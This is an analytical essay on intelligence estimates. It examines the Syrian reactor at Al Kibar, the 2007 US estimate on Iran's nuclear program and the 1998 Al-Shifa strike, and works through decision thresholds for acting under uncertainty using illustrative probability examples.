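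Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, thought the photographs mattered less than this suggests. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces his account. A foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor, but he said his analysts would soon have reached the same conclusion without it, because in the spring of 2007 Syria began laying pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system. The analysts had listed the inconsistencies in each rival explanation, including a conventional power plant and a water-treatment plant, and found the reactor explanation hardest to refute.

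The pipes were a good sign of a reactor. A power plant would need them too, but the site had no turbines or fuel storage for one, and no pipes led on to fields or a treatment works. However, analysts got the photographs and the evidence of the pipes at about the same time, so nobody can test what they would have concluded from the pipes alone. Lewis wrote that he was "inherently suspicious" of such a flattering account.

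The sources on Al Kibar were also much more independent than those on Iraq, where several reports often came from one informant or one set of forged papers. Satellite images showed the outside of the building, photographs taken on the ground showed the inside, and other reporting covered visits and purchases. Even if someone had faked a photograph, Syria would still have laid pipes to the river and poured concrete in the right places. The officials never said where the photographs came from, so they may have had the same source as the foreign partner's report. If so, analysts should count the two as one sign, but the satellite images of the pipes and the demolished building would still be separate evidence.

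### Four claims with separate confidence

The officials said they had told President Bush four things, and they gave reporters a confidence level for each.

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs, satellite images, exposed concrete |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High | Visits by senior staff from Yongbyon, purchases for Syria |
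| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher later | Resemblance to Yongbyon, a suspected cargo delivery in 2006, signs of North Korean advice after the strike |
| The reactor was meant to make plutonium for weapons | Low | No other use seemed plausible |

These officials did not layer their judgments, which would have made the weapons claim look as well supported as the claim that the site was a reactor. One of them explained that "low" described how much evidence lay behind the claim, not whether they were "more or less sure" of it. They believed the reactor was for weapons but had not detected the other parts of a weapons program.

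Many listeners found this confusing. A reporter asked whether the United States had told Israel that it had low confidence in a weapons purpose, and both intelligence officials broke in to say he had misunderstood. *Cloak and stagger*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, called the wording "linguistic fumbling" after so much evidence. On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) gave no confidence level and said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

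The officials were partly to blame, because they never said how probable a weapons purpose was. One said there was "no other reason" for the reactor, which sounds nearly certain, and then gave the claim low confidence. National Intelligence University researchers noted that a near-certain judgment with low confidence makes little sense. The officials could have said that a weapons purpose was likely, that this judgment depended mainly on ruling out other uses, and that finding a plant to extract plutonium would make them more confident.

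The reactor's resemblance to North Korea's Yongbyon reactor is only moderately good evidence of North Korean help, since Syria might have copied the same old design. The CIA stressed that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the past 35 years, but a reporter objected that the design went back to Calder Hall, an early British reactor, and had been publicly known for decades. Lewis made a similar point and wondered whether Syria could have done more of the work itself.

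The people and purchases were better evidence. In 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. World Nuclear News' *US convinced of Syria's covert activity* adds that Yongbyon scientists had applied for visas to visit Syria. An undated photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, beside a car with Syrian license plates. These signs show nuclear contacts more clearly than work at Al Kibar, which is a good reason for the lower confidence in the claim about this reactor.

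### Inferring the purpose by elimination

The officials inferred mostly by ruling out the alternatives that the reactor was meant to make plutonium for a Syrian weapons program. It had no power lines or switching equipment, so it could not supply electricity. It was also less suitable for research than the nuclear facilities Syria already had, including a small research reactor supplied by China. The officials considered whether North Korea had built it for its own use, as a secret replacement for Yongbyon, and judged that it probably had not.

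The case against electricity generation was strong, because a reactor cannot supply a grid without generators and power lines. Research was harder to rule out, since governments sometimes build poor research reactors. The list of purposes may also have been incomplete, because Syria might have wanted the ability to make plutonium without having decided to build a bomb, much as James Clapper later described Iran's position.

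The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the list matters. The third column gives the chance that a reactor built for each purpose would lack generating equipment and be poorly suited to research.

| Purpose | Starting probability | Chance of these features | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for a weapons program | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Electricity | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
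| Research | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Something not on the list | 15% | 50% | 15% |

If the analyst leaves out the last row, the probability of a weapons purpose rises to 95% without any new evidence about the reactor.

Albright and other independent analysts objected that ruling out other uses did not prove that the reactor was for weapons. The Associated Press (2008) reported that they had little confidence in a weapons purpose, citing the lack of a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. One of the intelligence officials agreed that the reactor made no sense without such a plant, and said there was none near Al Kibar.

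Syria would have needed a reprocessing plant only after the reactor had run for some time, so it might not have built one yet. If a weapons program had a 30% chance of revealing a plant that early, and other programs had no chance, finding no plant would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and would lower the 80% in the example to 74%. The missing plant was a fair reason for caution, but not a strong sign of a peaceful purpose.

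The officials also could not say where Syria would get its uranium fuel. Any reactor needs fuel, whatever its purpose, so this mainly weakened the claim that the reactor was close to operating. In SpaceWar's *Atomic expert questions US claim over Syrian reactor*, one expert doubted that the building was a reactor at all, partly because there was no processing plant nearby, but that too bears mainly on whether it was close to operating. He also thought Syrians would not be "so stupid" as to copy a 40-year-old design. But an old design that needs no enriched uranium might suit a country without an enrichment plant.

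President Bashar al-Assad insisted that the site was an unused military position, and asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. The lack of guns was weak evidence for his account, since they would have drawn attention to a site that Syria was trying to hide.

The CIA treated Syria's secrecy as a sign of weapons, and called the demolition and cover-up "inconsistent with peaceful nuclear intentions". The secret construction supports the CIA's view. The IAEA's rules required Syria to submit the design of any nuclear facility well before it started building, and a state with a peaceful reactor would usually have little reason to break them. The cover-up after the strike is a weaker sign, because by then Syria had an undeclared reactor to hide and would probably have destroyed the evidence whatever the reactor was for.

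### What inspectors found

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had buried the remains and put up a new building on top. Their samples still contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that these came from Israeli munitions, but the agency considered that unlikely, given the particles' characteristics. Syria refused access to three related locations and stopped answering the agency's letters in August 2009.

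In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. NTI's profile lists ground photographs, satellite images, the uranium particles and inconsistencies in Syria's explanation among the reasons. The IAEA's conclusion was only partly independent of the American one, because the United States had shared its information with the agency in April 2008. The uranium particles were the main new evidence.

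Israel acknowledged the strike in March 2018 (IAEA, 2025). This settled who had bombed the building but added little evidence about what the building was, because Israel had been working with the CIA on the case since 2004 and the two governments' conclusions were not independent.

Much better evidence became available after Assad fell in December 2024. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from one of the three related locations contained processed uranium particles, some of them consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors who went there in August found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured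 for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

Excavators at Al Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment that the agency called consistent with a reactor. The equipment alone would not be decisive, because ordinary power plants need cooling too, but 55 tons of uranium fuel rods would be hard to explain without a reactor. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency confirmed that the reactor existed and that Syria had made fuel for it domestically.

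In 2008, analysts could not account for the fuel. Inspectors later found it hidden behind walls, so the earlier failure to find it was much weaker evidence than the missing orders for centrifuge parts in Iraq.

The inspectors also partly answered Albright's objection about reprocessing. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that the agency linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities". A country without nuclear power plants has little civilian use for plutonium, so the plan makes a weapons purpose more likely. If a planned reprocessing site is five times more likely with a weapons program than without one, the 80% in the earlier example rises to 95%. The earlier reduction for the missing plant no longer applies, because the new finding suggests Syria had not yet built it.

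Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, has not drawn that conclusion publicly. In September 2026 he called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons, but added that intentions "cannot be judged". Newsday reported in 2025 that he had told the Associated Press some of Syria's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons". His later caution fits the inspectors' evidence, which covers buildings and materials. Reports of the inspections mention no warhead design, and the officials in 2008 did not mention one either.

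North Korea's role in building the reactor also remains an inference. The IAEA said in 2011 that its information suggested North Korean assistance, but Grossi said in September 2026 that he had no instructions to investigate further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Albright's institute said the new findings left gaps about North Korea's help and the full scope of the reprocessing project. The IAEA's board then voted unanimously to end its investigation (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear*). It encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi for further updates, so evidence of who helped build the reactor could still turn up.

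## The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2007, while CIA analysts were identifying the reactor at Al Kibar, US agencies were finishing a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program. The agencies again gave each of several claims its own confidence level, but most readers noticed only the first claim, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. According to Treverton, President Bush, who was pressing other governments for sanctions on Iran, called the wording "eye-popping".

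### What the agencies judged

The agencies released their main conclusions on December 3, 2007, in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007).

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military bodies worked on nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, for at least several years | High |
| It did so mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
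| It had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| It was at least keeping open the option to develop weapons | Moderate to high |

In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization (turning nuclear material into a working bomb) and secret uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded the uranium work Iran had declared to inspectors, including the enrichment it had resumed in January 2006 and was expanding at Natanz.

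The agencies also wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that it was "determined" to do so.

The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council accepted that the known activities had stopped. Because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that this meant Iran's entire weapons program had stopped. Suppose an analyst is 96% sure that the known activities ended and 75% sure that, if they did, no unknown work continued. The probability that everything stopped is then 72%, so a judgment of "almost certain" about the known activities becomes only "likely" for the whole program.

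### Where the hypothesis is drawn

For Iran, as for other states, getting fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) was harder than building a weapon around it. Analysts generally assume that a state can finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material (Squassoni 2007, *Understanding the NIE*).

A state can work on both at once, so the slower job sets the date. Write E for the time until Iran has enough uranium, R for the time until it resumes weapon work, and W for how long that work takes. Ignoring final assembly, the time to a bomb is

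T = the larger of E and R + W

If enrichment needs five more years and weapon work needs two, Iran could do no weapon work for three years and still have a bomb in five.

For this reason the agencies' forecasts changed much less than their view of the weapons program. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, although the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted it could do so before 2013.

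The agencies' findings therefore support different answers, depending on what a reader takes a weapons program to be.

| What counts as a weapons program | Did Iran have one in mid-2007, on the agencies' findings? |
|---|---|
| Weapon design and secret uranium work | No, with moderate confidence |
| Any work that brings a bomb closer | Yes, because enrichment continued |
| An effort to keep the option open | Yes, with moderate-to-high confidence |
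| An intention to build a bomb | Unknown |

Critics thought the agencies had relied on the wrong evidence. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) collected their objections for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director, complained that the agencies had defined a weapons program in a way that excluded the main cause of international alarm. Phillips added that Iran had only one power reactor under construction, and that Russia had agreed to supply its fuel for as long as it ran. Iran therefore had little civilian need for an enrichment plant, and it had kept the plant secret until an opposition group exposed it.

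These are fair signs of a weapons purpose, but a definition that included all enrichment would have had a different fault. The purpose of the declared plants was in dispute, and if the agencies had counted them as part of a weapons program, Iran would have had one by definition, whatever it meant to do with the uranium. Fuhrmann and Tkach's rule that army involvement makes a plant military has the same fault. The agencies could have avoided both faults by answering each row separately at the top of the summary.

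Squassoni observed that many readers took the halt to mean that Iran no longer wanted nuclear weapons. The halt was weak evidence for that. Weapon design is hard to explain as civilian work, and pausing it need not delay a bomb, so a government that still wanted one had good reason to suspend the work under pressure. If such a government would do so 60% of the time, and a government that had given up on a bomb would do so 95% of the time, then an analyst who was 70% sure that Iran wanted a bomb should lower that figure only to about 60%, even if they were certain the halt had happened.

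According to The Washington Times (2008), officials later said that the opening sentence referred only to work on a nuclear warhead, although their own definition, in the footnote, also covered secret enrichment.

### From the June draft to publication

A nearly final draft reached Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, in early June 2007. Fingar recalls that its judgments were essentially the same as those of 2005, including the judgment that Iran sought nuclear weapons. But Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, wrote in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that analysts were going to lower their confidence from high to medium. They had no information to the contrary, but their evidence was aging and they had little fresh data to support it.

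New intelligence had begun to arrive in the first half of the year, and the council delayed the estimate while analysts evaluated the material. The published summary did not describe it. Gareth Porter, who argues that the 2001 and 2005 estimates wrongly reversed the burden of proof, writes that the CIA obtained personal communications of suspected weapons specialists. Analysts took these as evidence that Iran's government had ended the program in late 2003.

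The analysts reassessed the old evidence along with the new and were especially worried that Iran had planted the new material. An unnamed British official quoted by Phillips thought that Iranians who knew the Americans were listening might have lied on the phone. Some commentators suspected that a defector from Iran's Revolutionary Guards was a double agent.

Fingar replied, in the interview *Fingar* with Greg Bruno, that three teams had run rigorous counterintelligence checks and all had ruled out deception. He added that the information did not come from a single source or document. The teams probably examined the same material, so their checks were not fully independent. But the content of the information also counts against deception. Iran denied ever having a weapons program, and planted evidence that it had stopped one in 2003 would have shown that the denial was false. Iran might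 have accepted this to relieve the pressure on it, but a forger would more naturally have supported the official story.

The finished estimate had 140 pages and about 1,500 source notes. An annex set out alternative hypotheses about what the new information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities. Under rules the agencies had adopted after the Iraq failure, the heads of the collecting agencies had to assess the strengths and weaknesses of their own sources, and the CIA's clandestine service checked that the draft did not rely on any source that an agency had recalled. A separate standards staff reviewed the text. Hayden says he also had Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the officer in charge of the estimate, in his office for several afternoons and told them to "prove it".

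The agency heads met on November 27 and decided at the start not to publish the estimate or its main judgments. They put the halt in the first sentence because it was the most significant change and the new analytic standards required them to highlight changed judgments. They were writing for senior officials who already understood the issues.

Within days, Bush overruled the decision not to publish. The United States had used the 2005 judgment to persuade other governments to act against Iran, and Fingar thought it had some duty to tell them that the judgment had changed. The White House also expected a leak. Congress had already asked for an unclassified summary, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, felt unable to rewrite the summary for the public because he expected members of Congress to compare the two versions and accuse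 the White House of manipulation.

### Objections and replies

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush noted that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions faded. Fingar had meant the estimate to tell policymakers instead that they did not have much time but seemed to have a way to stop Iran without war, according to his 2009 lecture, quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* (2009).

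Fingar rejected the charge that the estimate was narrow. He said the full document covered enrichment and missiles at length, and that critics were reacting to a two-and-a-half-page summary. If he had expected the summary to become public, he would have kept the judgments but reminded readers that a bomb needs fissile material, which Iran was still working to produce. Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that he "probably would change a few things" if he could redo the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA chief says Iran still pursuing nuclear bomb*.

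Treverton admires the care that went into the estimate but accepts much of this criticism. He points out that the agencies never explained in the summary that the supply of material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. He thinks they should have opened with a prominent warning about what the estimate did not cover. He also finds it hard to believe that they did not foresee the reaction the summary would cause in Congress, even if it stayed secret.

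The public evidence is weakest for the claim about why Iran halted the program. The agencies had high confidence that Iran was responding mainly to the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that Iran was reacting to the American invasions of neighboring Afghanistan and Iraq. He dated the halt to February 2003, but his argument is stronger with the agencies' date of fall 2003, because US forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein by then. Phillips cites Libya, whose leader reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he gave up his weapons programs because he feared an American attack.

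The exposure of Natanz in August 2002 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 both came before the halt, so the timing doesn't show which one led to it. A frightened government might have responded to both. Only evidence of what Iran's leaders were thinking could distinguish between the two explanations, and the agencies released none.

The cause of the halt also mattered for policy. Because the agencies thought pressure had worked, they inferred that Iran weighed costs and benefits, and from this that some mix of threats and incentives might extend the halt. They worded these inferences cautiously, using terms such as "suggests" and "might". If fear of invasion was the main cause, the halt might have become less secure by 2007, when American troops were tied down in Iraq and Afghanistan.

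Bush wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. Squassoni called the estimate a backlash against its predecessors. The agencies had assumed in 2002 that Iraq intended to build weapons, and critics said they had made the same assumption about Iran in 2005. In the 2007 estimate, they stated that they did not assume Iran intended to build them. Hayden answered that the analysts had followed the data, although they knew their conclusion would make it harder for the United States to isolate Iran.

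The June draft supports him. The same analysts, with the same memories of Iraq, were ready to repeat the 2005 judgment until the new intelligence came in, so a wish to avoid another false alarm can't explain the reversal by itself. It could still have made them more willing to believe the new reports. Despite the halt, Hayden said in March 2008 that Iran was still pursuing a bomb.

Critics also asked how soon the agencies would notice a restart, since they had taken about four years to notice the halt. Treverton reports that the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would detect one quickly. That doubt is a good reason to be less confident in the claim about mid-2007 than in the claim about 2003, as the agencies were. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has restarted within the past year, and a 30% chance that US intelligence would have noticed such a restart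 by now. Hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate of a restart only to about 15%.

### What later evidence adds

US officials repeated the main findings for years, and in 2010 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said they "still hold true". The agencies completed another estimate that year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *U.S. Intelligence Estimates and the Iranian Nuclear Program*, it reportedly took a broader view and no longer separated weapon work from enrichment.

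The fullest independent assessment came in December 2015, when the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place afterwards. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* adds that the later activities "were not part of a coordinated effort". The inspectors found no credible indications of such work after 2009, and judged that it had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills and technology.

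These findings support the judgment that Iran stopped an organized program. They fit less well with a literal reading of the footnote, which counted any weapon design work, coordinated or not. The agencies had partly allowed for this by writing that Iran was still doing research with commercial and conventional military uses, some of which would also be "of limited use" for nuclear weapons. Still, the reservation of the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council has held up better than the majority's high confidence.

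In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse outside Tehran. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker argue in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the documents show the 2007 estimate was wrong. Minutes from August and September 2003 record officials dividing warhead work into "overt" and "covert" parts. The overt part would go to universities and institutes, where it could pass for civilian research. One official said staff numbers would not decrease. In October the program's head, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, wrote that the aim was to "announce the closure of Project Amad", Iran's name for the program, while special activities continued as scientific research.

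The documents are good evidence of what Iranian officials planned in 2003 but weaker evidence of what they did afterwards. For later years, Albright and his co-authors rely partly on a planning paper, reportedly from 2007, about research toward a neutron source for starting a nuclear explosion. That paper is consistent with the IAEA's finding of scattered work until 2009, but it does not show that Iran still had a program on the scale of 2003. They also write that there is "no evidence" that Iran ever fully halted the program, but evidence that every part of a secret program had ended would be very hard to find.

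Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), a Harvard group that viewed some of the same archive, reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*. They found that Iran had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. They wrote that its government ordered a halt to "most of the program" in late 2003, and that the documents do not establish what plans it has had since.

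Both groups depended on Israel for access. Israel had removed roughly a fifth of the archive, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, and its officials believed this was a representative sample. Israel's government opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and had reason to choose documents that made the program look active. Selection seems less of a problem for the government analysts, since Israel later gave its entire collection to the IAEA and the United States, as the Belfer Center's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents* notes.

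Albright, Heinonen and colleagues also object that people who say in public that the program ended usually just cite the 2007 estimate. If so, the repeated endorsements are circular reporting and add little to the original judgment. Fingar writes in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the agencies reexamined the evidence several times over the next twelve years, with newer information, and confirmed the main findings. He is defending his own work, and outsiders can't check the evidence. But Fakhrizadeh's note about closing the project does not come from the American estimate, so some of the evidence for at least a formal closure is not circular.

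By 2022, in *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, Albright was describing Iran's activities differently, as a "readiness program" instead of a traditional weapons program. He wrote that Iran could produce weapons on demand and used civilian or non-nuclear military projects as cover. This is close to what the agencies in 2007 called keeping the option open. Much of his disagreement with them is therefore about whether such readiness counts as a weapons program, though they also disagree about how much weapon work continued after 2003.

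For years the US agencies wrote in their annual threat assessments that Iran was not pursuing weaponization. According to *Steps to Weaponization*, published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, a July 2024 assessment omitted this statement, at a time when US and Israeli intelligence had reportedly seen possible weapon work. The omission suggested less certainty, but it was not a finding that Iran had restarted the program. In March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was larger than ever.

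## How sure is sure enough to act

Gabbard's testimony in March 2025 was an estimate of what Iran was doing. The decision whether to bomb Iran also depended on how much harm would follow from attacking if Iran was not building a weapon, or from holding back if it was. Intelligence agencies estimate the probability and political leaders weigh the harms, so two governments can agree on the estimate and still act differently.

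### The action threshold

For officials, a false alarm means acting against an innocent program, and a miss means leaving a prohibited one alone. Here p is the probability that the program is prohibited, F is how much worse a false alarm is than leaving an innocent program alone, and M is how much worse a miss is than acting against a prohibited one.

Acting is a mistake only if the program is innocent, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Not acting has an average cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

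p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and so

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting. If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If a false alarm is three times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%.

Four independent signs put the probability for the pesticide plant at 90%, above both the 20% and 75% thresholds. When three of the signs came from one informant, the probability was 50%, above only the 20% threshold. Officials with the 75% threshold therefore need to know where the reports came from, while those with the 20% threshold would act either way.

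Officials who don't want to put a number on the harm from a false alarm or a miss can instead ask how much worse a false alarm would have to be for them to hold back. At a 90% probability that the threat is real, or odds of 9:1, acting is the better choice unless a false alarm would be more than nine times as bad as a miss.

The loss from a miss also depends on how well the action would work. Suppose acting causes a loss K whether or not the program is prohibited, a completed prohibited program would do harm D, and acting would prevent a share s of that harm. The loss from a false alarm is then K, the loss from a miss is s × D − K, and the threshold is K / (s × D). If D is ten times K, the threshold is 10% for an action that prevents all of the harm and 40% for one that prevents a quarter of it. An action that prevents less than a tenth isn't worth taking even if officials are certain the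 program is prohibited.

### Several acts, several thresholds

Governments can do many things about a suspicious plant besides bombing it or ignoring it. The table gives invented costs for four of them.

| Act | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Threshold | Justified at 50%? | Justified at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 1:49 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for access to the plant | 1:9 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
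| Impose sanctions | 3:2 | 60% | No | Yes |
| Bomb the plant | 19:1 | 95% | No | No |

The thresholds rise because the later acts are harder to undo. Deaths are permanent, whereas a government can lift mistaken sanctions and pay compensation.

A "yes" means only that the act is better than doing nothing. At 96%, all four acts pass that test, but bombing could still be the worst of them if inspectors could settle the question within a month. Officials also need more precise estimates near a threshold. On the US scale, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so an official with a 60% threshold for sanctions can't tell from that word whether to impose them.

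### What another look is worth

Officials can also postpone the decision and gather more evidence. Suppose that bombing an innocent plant does 30 units of harm and sparing a prohibited one does 10, so that the threshold for bombing is a 75% probability that the plant is prohibited. An ordinary inspection would find a hidden weapons line 60% of the time and a thorough one 90% of the time, and neither would raise false alarms.

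| Probability now | Best decision now | Its average cost | Average cost after an ordinary inspection | Average cost after a thorough inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave the plant alone | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | Bomb it | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

At a probability of 50%, an ordinary inspection reduces the expected loss by three units, because officials would bomb the plant if inspectors found something and leave it alone otherwise. They should wait for the result unless the delay adds more than three units of loss. At 90%, the same inspection has no benefit, because even if inspectors found nothing, the probability would fall only to 78% and officials would still bomb. A thorough inspection would help, because a clean result would lower the probability to 47% and officials would then leave the plant alone.

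The threshold formula contains only a probability, but analytic confidence still matters. When confidence is low, one new report could change the estimate a lot, which is a reason to gather more evidence if there is time.

Delay is also risky, because a request for access reveals the suspicion, and the state may move its equipment or finish the program before inspectors arrive.

### Al-Shifa and Kumchang-ri

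In August 1998 the United States suspected two sites of weapons work, and it bombed one and inspected the other. Al Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on August 7, and thirteen days later American cruise missiles hit al Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory, and a laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. Officials also linked the factory to al Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, through his investments in Sudan's military industry.

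The soil was one sign, and it showed a weapons purpose only if the agent sampled the right ground without contaminating the sample, the laboratory identified the chemical correctly, the chemical came from the factory, and the people running the factory intended it for nerve agent. If each of these four conditions was 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of all four was 41%.

Officials had known little about the factory before the strike. They had said that it made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of them. They learned only after the strike that a Saudi-based businessman had bought it several months earlier. In 1999 the US government released his bank accounts, which it had frozen on suspicion that he had ties to terrorism. Nobody outside the government has confirmed the soil result.

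President Clinton's advisers continued to defend the decision. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, later told the 9/11 Commission that he had imagined deciding against the strike and then seeing nerve gas released in the New York subway. If wrongly holding back would be that terrible, a probability of 41% is more than enough to justify the strike. But the strike could prevent such an attack only if the gas was going to come from this factory and had not already left it.

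The strike on the factory was also less urgent than the one on the camps, where the CIA expected bin Laden to attend a meeting that day. Unless officials thought a chemical attack was imminent, they could have taken a second soil sample and checked who owned the factory before striking.

Three days before the strike on Al-Shifa, *The New York Times* reported that US agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Satellites had photographed a very large excavation. A reactor or plutonium plant there would have broken a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its known plutonium production. Bombing the site could have started a war in Korea, so the United States asked for access.

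North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999. Washington also promised more food aid but said it was not a payment. In May, American inspectors found a large complex of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant and was poorly suited to either, although it could not rule out some other nuclear use.

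The visit was informative because North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment but would have found it much harder to disguise the size and layout of the tunnels. However, the visit covered only one mountain, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere.

### One reactor, two decisions

In 2007 Israel asked President Bush to bomb the building at Al Kibar, which the CIA had identified with high confidence as a reactor. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls telling Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. They had only low confidence that Syria had one. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle it. Israel considered a Syrian bomb an "existential threat",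 Crail reports, and destroyed the building "without any green light" from the United States.

The two governments had shared their evidence, so they probably disagreed mostly about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Syria was Israel's neighbor and enemy, so missing a real weapons program would have been far worse for Israel than for the United States. A false alarm would have been especially damaging for Bush, who had already invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

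Bush's stated reason was weaker than this, because he treated low confidence as if it meant low probability. The CIA could think of no other plausible use for the reactor. If the probability of a weapons purpose was about 80%, as in the earlier example, Bush's refusal makes sense only if a false alarm would have been more than four times as bad as a miss. He may have believed that, but then he should have weighed the two harms openly instead of waiting for a finding from his agencies.

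Israel also saw a deadline, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. But US officials had found no source of fuel, and Crail notes that the fuel would have needed weeks or months of testing inside the reactor. On the evidence available in 2007, there was probably time for Bush's demand. The 55 tons of fuel rods that inspectors found in 2026 make Israel's hurry look more reasonable, if Syria had already made them by 2007.

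Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized the United States for withholding its information from his inspectors and Israel for undermining "the due process of verification". The strike made it harder to find out what the reactor was for, because Syria then buried the remains.

### Iran in June 2025

Israel started bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 21. According to CBS News, US agencies had thought that Iran's supreme leader had not restarted the weapons program, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown. President Trump called Gabbard "wrong" and said that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb. Sherman (2025), a fact-checker, found that Iran had been close to having bomb-grade uranium, but that experts thought it would have needed from months to two years to make a bomb ready for launch.

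The day after the American strikes, an interviewer asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether US intelligence had seen an order from the supreme leader to build a weapon. Rubio answered, "That's irrelevant", according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio With Margaret Brennan of CBS's Face the Nation*.

Rubio was partly right. The agencies had described what Iran was doing in March, while the decision to strike depended on what it would do later if left alone. A state with a large stock of highly enriched uranium might make a bomb soon after deciding to, so its enemies might not have time to react. But Iran's intentions still mattered. If Iran was 10% likely to build a bomb within a few years, the strikes prevented much less harm, on average, than if it was 70% likely. Reports about the supreme leader's orders were among the best evidence for choosing between those figures.

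The benefit of the strikes also depended on how long they delayed Iran, and US agencies gave different estimates. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe soon cited new intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and Gabbard made a similar claim, according to Just Security. The threshold for acting could be several times higher if the delay was a few months rather than years.

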